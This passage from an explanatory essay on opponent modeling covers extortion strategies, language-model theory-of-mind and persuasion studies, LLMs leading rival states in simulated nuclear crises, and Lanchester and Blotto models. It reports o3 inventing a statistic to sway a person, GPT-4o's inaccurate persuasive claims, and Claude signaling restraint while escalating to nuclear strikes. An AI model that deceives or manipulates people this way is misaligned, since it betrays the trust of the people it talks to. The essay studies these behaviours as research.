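| Extorter | 1 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3 |

The extorter beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by 2.36 to 1.45. But if nearly everyone plays win-stay, lose-shift, an extorter earns 2.36 while the others earn 3. If nearly everyone is an extorter, they earn 1 each while a newcomer playing win-stay, lose-shift earns 1.45. Extorters become rarer in both cases. In simulations by Adami and Hintze, players using a rule that fixes the opponent's score also died out, even though they beat win-stay, lose-shift in direct play.

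The results are similar in tournaments without evolution. Shulman reports that the biologists Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament with about 20 strategies, in which an extortionate rule came second in matches won but second to last in total points. Only a strategy that always defected won more matches, and it finished last on points.

This objection doesn't affect the result for two players. A single extorter who never meets another avoids the problem. The mathematicians Sigmund and Nowak remarked, in a comment published alongside Press and Dyson's recollections, that the "evolutionary" opponents in the original proof adapt but do not evolve, since evolution needs a population.

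Extorters could also avoid it by recognizing one another and cooperating among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculated that users of their score-fixing rule who did this would take over from players who always defect if they made up more than 20% of the population at the start. If their opponents also learned to tell the two groups apart and cooperated only among themselves, the rule's users would need to start with more than 69%.

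## Language models reading and changing people's beliefs

In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 chose much better moves once researchers told it what its opponent expected. Persuasion is harder because the persuader has to change what the other person believes or wants in a way that leads to a particular choice. Intuitively, this takes a good model of the other person's mind. Researchers can test this with language models, which persuade people well, by controlling what the models know about the people they talk to.

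### Questions about beliefs

Psychologists test young children with stories about *false beliefs*. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket is keeping track of what Sally believes as well as where the marble is. Early tests of language models used written versions of such stories, and the models often answered correctly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM also matched or nearly matched adults on higher-order questions, such as what one character thinks another believes. But in 2023 Ullman showed that GPT-3 failed after changes to the stories that seem trivial to people, such as making a container transparent.

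De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models could not have seen them in training. Newer models that reason in steps before answering, including GPT-5, handled the altered stories better than models without such reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that these models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

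Even a perfect score would leave doubt about whether a model was reasoning about Sally's beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to answer the question about her. Povinelli and Vonk made the same kind of objection about chimpanzees. Moore and colleagues also object that the test-taker only observes Sally and never has to act on what she believes.

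### Giving characters false beliefs

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally story by having the model give a character a false belief. The model receives a list of goals. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model can achieve this by putting Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception without her seeing. Harder tasks combine several beliefs or involve what one character believes about another's beliefs.

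The 600 tasks consisted of 120 sets of goals, each placed in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Six models each attempted all 600 tasks. Forty people attempted 15 each, together covering every task once.

| | Tasks with a false belief (440) | Tasks with only true beliefs (160) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% |
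| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88% |

The sixth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed every false-belief task. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people on these tasks, and it did about as well as people on true-belief tasks.

A model can give Olivia a true belief about the laptop just by letting her see where it is. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, usually managed that, but it completed only one of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Those tasks require a model to keep track of what each character has seen and stop them from seeing more.

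Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story, but GPT-5's answers poorly predicted what it could do. It got at least one question wrong for 102 of the false-belief tasks, yet succeeded in 74 of those when it had to produce the beliefs itself.

The human result is a modest baseline, because the participants were online workers who had one attempt at each task. More importantly, the characters don't behave like opponents. They go wherever the model sends them, believe exactly what they see and never suspect that they are being manipulated. The model also doesn't have to ask what they believe, because it can infer that from what they have seen.

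### A game in which the persuader has to ask

Moore and colleagues study *planning theory of mind*, which means finding out what someone believes and wants, then choosing actions that change those beliefs to produce a desired behavior. They test it with a persuasion game called MindGames. Suppose Anna wants another player, the target, to choose proposal A out of three proposals for regulating language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things: safety, public trust and the speed of development. Anna knows all nine of these facts, but the target knows only five.

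The target also has likes and dislikes, which vary from game to game. Suppose it likes all three things, and gives a proposal one point for each thing that it knows the proposal raises and takes one away for each thing that it knows the proposal lowers. The scores could then look like this:

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
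| Also that A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts, including that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Anna loses if she tells the target either nothing or everything. If she mentions only one of the two facts that help her, A and C tie and the target keeps its earlier choice. To win, she has to tell it both facts and hold back the ones about B. Which facts help her depends on what the target likes. If it disliked speed, telling it that A raises speed would count against A.

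In the *revealed* version of the game, Anna can see what the target knows and likes. In the *hidden* version, she has to ask.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal according to its preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and believed every fact it heard. Flattery and eloquence had no effect on it, and no stock argument worked reliably because its preferences varied. Moore and colleagues therefore take success in the hidden version as a sign of planning theory of mind. With people as targets, the researchers could not tell whether a persuader had understood the person or was just good at rhetoric.

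Some games can still be won by luck. If a persuader picks one of the nine facts at random $n$ times, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

$$\frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

The first term counts the sequences of picks that avoid both harmful facts. The second removes those that miss one of the helpful facts, and the third adds back those that miss both, which the second term removed twice. The chance is highest with six picks, at 7.5%.

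### Better at using information than at getting it

These experiments tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It played about 200 games against the bot in each version. The human results came from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which 124 people played 401 games. The table also includes two later experiments with people as targets.

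| Target | Persuader | Success with mind hidden | Success with mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned likes | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned likes | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than picking facts at random when the bot's mind was hidden, but it did about three times as well as people when the bot's mind was revealed. An older model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in the 2025 study. It scored 78% in the revealed version and did not clearly beat chance in the hidden one.

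In the hidden version, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. Disclosing too much is risky because a persuader can't take back a fact that turns out to hurt. In one game, o3 began by praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, and didn't ask whether the bot liked these things until its fourth message. The bot disliked both. o3 then insisted that the proposal's effect on safety was much larger than the others, which made no difference to the bot. One person who won began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked.

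When o3 could see the bot's mind, it could usually work out which facts to disclose, but it was bad at finding out what it needed to know. Other language models had similar trouble in hide-and-seek and in the level-k tests. People seem to have struggled instead with choosing the facts, since seeing the bot's mind did not help them. Some of them never won, while a few won every game.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behavior, whereas o3 associates situations with strategies that tend to work in them. But they acknowledge other explanations for its failure. It may have had trouble planning over many steps or keeping track of what it still had to find out. It may also have been unprepared for such an unhelpful conversation partner, since language models learn mostly from people who cooperate when they talk. These experiments can't show which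 explanation is right, and because o3 is an old model, its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target of persuasion. They were assigned likes and dislikes to act on and offered a $1 bonus if they ended up with the best proposal for them. With minds hidden, o3 persuaded them in 51% of games, even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game. It had persuaded the bot in 6%. Human persuaders succeeded with people in 34% of games. The gap between o3 and human persuaders could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but o3's lead was clearer with minds revealed (66% against 35%, p = 0.005).

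Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. With minds hidden, it would have agreed with the persuader in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The human targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%, so these results don't mean they were gullible. But the bot is a low standard, because it uses only the facts the persuader chose to share. The targets' bonuses averaged 9 cents, while the persuaders, who earned $1 for each success, averaged 55 cents.

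People might have been easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas a person might have gone along with the persuader. People also volunteered information, for example by asking which option would be best for the environment, so o3 could learn what they wanted without asking. Moore and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because if the persuaders had used that information to pick the right facts, the same facts would have convinced the bot too.

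The persuaders must also have had some success with methods that don't work on the bot, such as changing how much someone cared about something. In a conversation about ocean energy in the third experiment, one person told o3 that they cared most about the health of the oceans. It replied that one proposal's turbines would increase local biodiversity by more than 20%. The proposals in the game list only whether something goes up, goes down or stays the same, so o3 had made up the figure. In this game o3 could see the person's answers to a survey about such preferences, and its first message had already claimed that the proposal would be good for marine life.

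The third experiment used the targets' own views, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now succeed by changing what targets wanted as well as what they knew. When the targets' views were hidden, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%, a difference too small to show that either was better. In the revealed version, persuaders saw the target's survey answers, and o3 succeeded in 94% of games and human persuaders in 54%.

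The 94% comes from only 18 games, because Moore and colleagues had to discard most of their data. Of the 413 games in the second experiment, they removed 47 unfinished ones and 182 in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, did not fit the target's assigned likes, leaving 184. They cut the third experiment from 422 games to 146 for the same reasons, removing 224 because the first choice did not fit the survey answers. A target who ignores their own likes can't fairly test a persuader who appeals to those likes, but discarding so many games makes the results less certain.

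Moore and colleagues reran their analysis after putting back the games with ill-fitting first choices. With minds revealed, o3's lead over people held up in both experiments. In the third, o3 also led significantly with minds hidden (p = 0.007), but its improvement from seeing people's survey answers was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). The evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do is therefore stronger than the evidence that knowing their minds helped it.

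They suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information, but their figures give this only weak support. In the second experiment, after they accounted for who the persuader was, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of different facts disclosed made no clear difference. The game may be a poor test of this idea, though, because it has only nine facts.

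### Facts and personal details

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In most conversations, the model tried to persuade the person of an assigned position. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards that position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

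Some of the models received personal information. In the simplest version, they got the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained the models on such information and nine details about each person, such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1.

What the models said mattered more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's views and experiences, worked less well than that basic instruction. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between set-ups. Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only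 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Predicting people's reactions also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for open-source models, but only 0.63 for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Predicting reactions this way is opponent modeling, but nobody designed the second model to represent what the person believes.

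The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, so persuasive models might just happen to make more claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test by limiting how much and how fast a model could write. They first compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

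Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the model and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They still trailed the model by 4.1 points. But when the model had to write about 51 words per reply and take about as long as a debater to respond, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7).

This is good evidence that the models' advantage came from how much text they could produce and how quickly. The limited model still tied with some of the world's best debaters, so it can't have been much worse than they were at the other parts of persuasion, including reading the other person. The advantage also extends to behavior, since in another of these experiments AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to the charity Save the Children.

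The best-known evidence for personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. When GPT-4 lacked it too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The same information did not detectably help human opponents.

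Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Author Correction* that this comparison contained a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (p = 0.07), so the experiment is compatible with either a large benefit or no benefit.

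If the benefit is real, the format may partly explain why it was larger than in the UK trials. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not rely on presenting many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

The results of other studies conflict too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported evidence that ads work better when ChatGPT adapts them to the reader's personality. But according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

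Much of this research is only indirectly about modeling minds. A persuader who knows that someone is a 45-year-old Republican can guess what such people tend to believe, but still knows little about what this person believes. The written reasons in the UK trials were much more direct evidence of what someone thought, but they also made little difference.

### How much the persuader needs to know about the person

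A persuader seems to need little prior knowledge of an individual who is willing to listen. But the models had learned a great deal about people in general from human writing and, in some cases, from thousands of earlier conversations. Anna could likewise do well in the number-guessing game by knowing what groups of students usually choose.

These trials may understate how much modeling the individual helps, because even a language model that started with no personal information could read what the person wrote. In the 2025 trials, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from it. Some of that gain may have come from answering the person's objections, although a conversation also has room for more facts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that having personal information should never hurt a persuader who uses it well, because they can always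 ignore it. How much it can help probably depends on the listener.

Seeing the rational bot's mind raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. Some people behave a little like the bot, such as a buyer who has a fixed list of requirements and reveals nothing unless asked. Moore and colleagues expect that people may be better than o3 at persuading listeners who think carefully about what they hear, but they haven't tested this.

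These experiments show that a model can change people's minds without knowing much about them as individuals, but they didn't test it on people who were trying to work out what it was trying to do. The people in the UK trials had agreed to a conversation for pay and had little reason to resist. MindGames instructed its human targets to listen to the other player to help them choose. The bot never asks why Anna hasn't mentioned proposal B, but a suspicious target would, and might take her silence as a sign that B is the better choice. Anna would then have to think about what the target believes she is hiding, which is order-2 reasoning.

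## Language models as rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models led rival nuclear-armed states in a simulated crisis. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, each side had to work out what the other was planning, and it had to forecast the other's next move before every decision. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

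### How a game works

One model leads Alpha, which has the larger nuclear arsenal, and the other leads Beta, which has the larger army. Each turn, both choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The models see only verbal descriptions, but each option also has a number, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that picks the option with the higher number generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is larger. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

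Every turn has three steps. The model first assesses the situation, including how far it can trust the opponent's statements and how predictable it is to the opponent. Then it forecasts the opponent's next action and gives its reasons. Finally, it chooses a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which need not match, and explains how the action fits the forecast. The opponent sees the signal and the action only after the turn ends. Each model also gets a record of the opponent's last five turns, and the worst betrayals stay on the record longer.

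Payne added accidents to the simulation. When a model picks an option at 125 or above, where nuclear signaling starts, the simulation has a 5% to 15% chance of raising that choice by one to three steps. Only that model is told that the change was an accident.

### Forecasts and results

Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. The win counts below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

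| | Average forecast error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne attributes the average forecast errors to the open-ended games in the main text, but they are based on about 650 forecasts, roughly two for every turn of the whole tournament. The averages therefore probably include the games with deadlines too, and there is no separate figure for accuracy in those games.

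The results only partly support the idea that modeling an opponent decides who wins. Claude, the best forecaster, won every open-ended game. But Gemini, the worst forecaster, beat GPT-5.2 in their only open-ended game, and GPT-5.2 won most of its games under deadlines, including all three against Claude.

The errors are also hard to compare between models because each model faced different opponents. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts and presumably lowered its average error.

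Bad forecasts don't seem to be the main reason GPT-5.2 lost the open-ended games. Under these rules a higher move usually beats a lower one, so knowing what the opponent will do is of little use to a player that won't go higher. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably watching for hesitation and "interpreting restraint as weakness". This described Claude well, but GPT-5.2 kept showing restraint and lost.

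GPT-5.2 often listed avoiding nuclear war among its objectives. Payne suspects that this comes from training on human feedback, which rewards models for answers that people judge harmless, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. If GPT-5.2 really preferred losing territory to risking nuclear war, Claude exploited that preference more than it outwitted GPT-5.2.

### Two forecasts of restraint

The deadline games contain clearer failures of modeling. In one, Claude and GPT-5.2 were in a standoff set to end after turn 12. By turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points, about one point short of winning outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took to mean that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude also wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but it still forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, which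 counts as 250. GPT-5.2 chose 850 and won outright.

Claude had identified the danger but gave it too little weight. It extrapolated from GPT-5.2's earlier moves, when it would have been more useful to consider what a losing leader would want to do with one or two turns left.

The other game was between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, in a scenario where the loser's government would be overthrown. It ended on turn 19 of 20:

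| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 (nuclear threat) | 80 (conventional assault) | 80 |
| 19 | 725 (several nuclear strikes) | 725 | 1000, through an accident |

Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced. For turn 19, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, worth 100 points, because it reasoned that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. The forecast would have been 625 points too low even without the accident.

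Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. The reasoning he quotes suggests it may not have. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing and expected Gemini to launch a large nuclear attack of its own. It did not mention that Gemini expected restraint, and the action it signaled that turn was the one it took. Its reputation had formed over 18 turns in which it may simply have been reluctant to escalate, and such a reputation can mislead an opponent even if no one planned it.

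In a third deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. It still forecast another threat, and lost that turn when GPT-5.2 chose 950 and an accident raised that to 1000.

### Reasoning about how the opponent sees you

Claude was the most systematic deceiver. When it chose options below 200, its action matched its signal 84% of the time. When it chose options between 200 and 500, its action exceeded its signal 70% of the time. On turn 40 of one game against GPT-5.2, it signaled 175 and chose 850. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude explaining one such jump by saying that its opponents "likely expect continued restraint", which it could exploit.

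That is only order 1, because it concerns what the opponent expected Claude to do. The best examples of order 2 concern accidents. After one of its own accidents, Gemini wrote that Beta probably now believed Gemini was more willing to take risks than it was, and Gemini planned to take advantage of this. Claude expressed the opposite concern after an accident, that it might have "revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate".

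Such remarks show that the models can produce order-2 reasoning, but not that they would do so unprompted, because in the first step of every turn they were told to assess how well the opponent predicted their moves and judged their credibility. Payne also doesn't report whether the models did better on turns where they reasoned this way.

The models were much worse at considering that an opponent's escalation might be accidental. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents treated these moves as deliberate or as a sign of bad character.

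The models also made a mistake Payne calls *projection*, assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it said it would. When Claude repeatedly escalated further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its escalation. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 could not imagine that someone would break their word on purpose. Anna made a similar mistake in the number-guessing game when she picked 0, as if everyone else had worked out the equilibrium too.

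Projection is a plausible reading, but GPT-5.2's explanation was more reasonable than it looks, because accidents in this simulation sometimes did make leaders lose control of their own escalation. The forecasts give mixed support for projection. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in the open-ended games and expected too little aggression, while Gemini was aggressive and expected too much. But Claude's actions were on average about as aggressive as Gemini's, and its forecasts had almost no bias.

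### Nuclear superiority without the will to use it

Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power in the open-ended games and still lost all four. He concludes that superiority gave it no leverage because its opponents believed it would not use the weapons. (The figure may not hold for every game. In one of the four, Claude called itself the declining hegemon in a scenario that gives this role to Alpha, so GPT-5.2 was probably leading Beta, with the smaller arsenal.)

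This result is less surprising given the rules. Territory depends mainly on how the two sides' moves compare, so an unused arsenal can only help by making the opponent more cautious, and Claude was not cautious.

GPT-5.2 seems to have won the deadline games described above by escalating, not by being feared, since Claude and Gemini were still forecasting restraint on the turn they lost. Payne instead attributes its improvement under deadlines to opponents coming to believe that it would use its weapons. They did rate its resolve as highly credible more often, in 67% of assessments compared with 43% in open-ended games.

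The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed off on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often didn't carry them out, whereas Claude made 34 and usually did. Opponents backed off at almost the same rate for both, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. If threats work by changing what an opponent believes, these mostly failed to do so, even when they came from the model that usually carried them out.

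### How far the results can be trusted

The reversal in GPT-5.2's results is based on twelve games. If its six wins had been distributed among them at random, the chance of losing all four open-ended games would have been about 3%. This suggests the reversal wasn't just chance, but the same model can behave differently when it replays the same situation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, each nuclear-policy question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation.

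It is also unclear whether the deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An attack ended 65% of 80 games when the number of rounds was unknown, and all 80 when it was known to be exactly ten. This supports Payne's view that a known end makes models more aggressive, although Chupilkin's game is far simpler.

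The rules may also have encouraged escalation in other ways. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents in Payne's simulation could only make a move more aggressive, and that they produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne's notes record both wars as choices by GPT-5.2, so the forecast errors may also count some accidents as misjudgments.

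League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closest to a replication. Their models led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. In the first two versions, the models set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect the objectives in a game drive escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data, which they think contains far more writing about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

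Decisive wins may depend on the set-up too. All of Payne's games had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations that ended mostly in stalemates, pauses or further bargaining.

The models' stated reasons may not have driven their choices, which is a bigger problem for judging whether modeling wins contests. Payne had each model write a forecast before choosing and passed it on to the next step, so the forecast could influence the choice. But the link was sometimes weak, since GPT-5.2 often described a danger accurately and then ignored it. Payne never removed the forecasting step or corrected a forecast to see whether play changed. Xie and colleagues ran a test of this kind in hide-and-seek by giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs. Claude may have won its open-ended games because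 it modeled its opponents well, or because it escalated to 850 when they did not.

No people played in these simulations. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, a model that learned to forecast other models could badly misjudge a frightened human leader, and a human leader might give in to threats that these models ignored.

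## Contests decided by numbers or speed

In Payne's nuclear simulations, a larger arsenal did little to help a model that was unwilling to use it. In other contests, numbers or speed affect the outcome more directly, and a large enough advantage can leave the stronger side with nothing to gain from anticipating its opponent. Simple models of these contests give rough thresholds for how large the advantage must be.

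### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out how numbers affect a gun battle. Suppose that Anna commands $A$ fighters and Ben commands $B$, and that all of them can aim at any enemy. Each of Anna's fighters disables $\alpha$ of Ben's per hour, and each of Ben's disables $\beta$ of hers. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A.$$

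The quantity $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ shows who will win. Its rate of change is

$$2\alpha A(-\beta B) - 2\beta B(-\alpha A) = 0,$$

so it keeps the same value throughout the battle. If that value is positive, Ben runs out of fighters first.

Suppose Anna has 2,000 fighters, Ben has 1,000, and they are equally good. When Ben's last fighter falls, Anna has

$$\sqrt{2000^2 - 1000^2} \approx 1{,}732$$

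left. She has lost 268 people and he has lost 1,000. Her advantage is so large because Ben's side takes twice as much fire and has half as many people to absorb it. To draw level, each of his fighters would have to be four times as effective as each of hers. If she outnumbered him three to one, they would have to be nine times as effective. This is the *square law*.

Numbers count for less when fighters can only fight one at a time, as when they use spears in a narrow pass. Each side then loses one fighter for every one it kills, and Anna finishes with 1,000 fighters. Some analysts of modern warfare use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which would leave her with about 1,500.

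These equations don't include what either side believes, whether the fighters are soldiers or copies of an AI program. But they assume that Anna's whole force fights together, and a clever opponent might prevent that. Suppose Ben has 1,500 fighters against her 2,000. In a single battle he loses, and she has about 1,323 left. If he can fight her force one half at a time, he beats the first 1,000 with about 1,118 survivors, then beats the second 1,000 and still has 500.

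To arrange this, Ben probably has to anticipate where Anna will send her people, or trick her into separating them. How much this helps him depends on how badly he is outnumbered. A force that fights in $k$ equal parts, one after another, is only as strong as a united force smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Anna's 2,000 can therefore beat Ben's 1,000 even if he splits them into three parts, and he has to split them into four to make the sides equal. So Anna can be outwitted to some extent and still win with a two-to-one advantage, but not with four to three.

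The law describes a shoot-out in which nobody runs away or hides. In real wars, the ratio of the two forces is a poor guide to who will win.

### Dividing troops among battlefields

In the *Colonel Blotto game*, which the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, two commanders each split their troops among $n$ battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible.

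Suppose there are five fields, Ben has 50 troops, and Anna has 250. Anna can send 50 to each field. Ben can match her on one field by sending everyone there, but he can't exceed her anywhere. If ties go to the larger army, Anna wins all five fields, even if she publishes her plan in advance. In general, if there are $n$ fields, a commander with $n$ times the opponent's troops needs no model of the opponent to win them all.

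With a smaller advantage, a fixed plan becomes risky. If Anna has 100 troops and puts 20 on each field, and Ben expects this, he sends 21 to each of two fields and wins both. If she sends 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, he can win the last three fields with 43 troops. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) notes that such games have no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed plans.

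The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006, and Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, later corrected some details. Let $r$ be the number of troops the stronger side has for each one on the weaker side. With three or more fields, the weaker side's expected share of them is

$$\frac{1}{2r} \;\text{ if } r \le \frac{n}{2}, \qquad \frac{2}{n} - \frac{2r}{n^2} \;\text{ if } \frac{n}{2} \le r \le n-1.$$

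With 100 troops against 50, $r$ is 2, so Ben still expects a quarter of the fields, or 1.25 out of five. Anna can hold him to that by choosing her numbers at random, so that each field is equally likely to get any number from 0 to 40 and the five numbers always add up to 100. If Ben sends $x$ troops to a field, for any $x$ up to 40, he wins it with probability $x/40$. His 50 troops win an average of 50/40 = 1.25 fields however he divides them within that limit, and knowing her method doesn't help him.

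Ben's best plan is to give up on some fields. For each field, he sends nobody with probability one half, and otherwise sends a random number of troops between 0 and 40. This concentrates his troops where they have a chance, and Anna can't tell which fields he has abandoned.

The table compares two ways Anna might play when Ben has 50 troops. In the last column, she divides her troops equally and Ben knows it.

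| Anna's troops | Fields Ben wins on average if both randomize well | Fields Ben wins if Anna splits equally and he knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 125 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

Being predictable hurts Anna most when the sides are equal. It doesn't hurt her at 125 troops, because she has 25 on every field and Ben can't send more than 25 to each of two fields. It hurts her a little again at 150 and 200, where Ben can still win one field if he knows her plan, and not at all from 250 upwards.

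So below the threshold of $n$ to one, Anna often has to worry about Ben predicting her, but she can deal with this without predicting him, by randomizing much as she did in matching pennies.

### People and a language model playing Blotto

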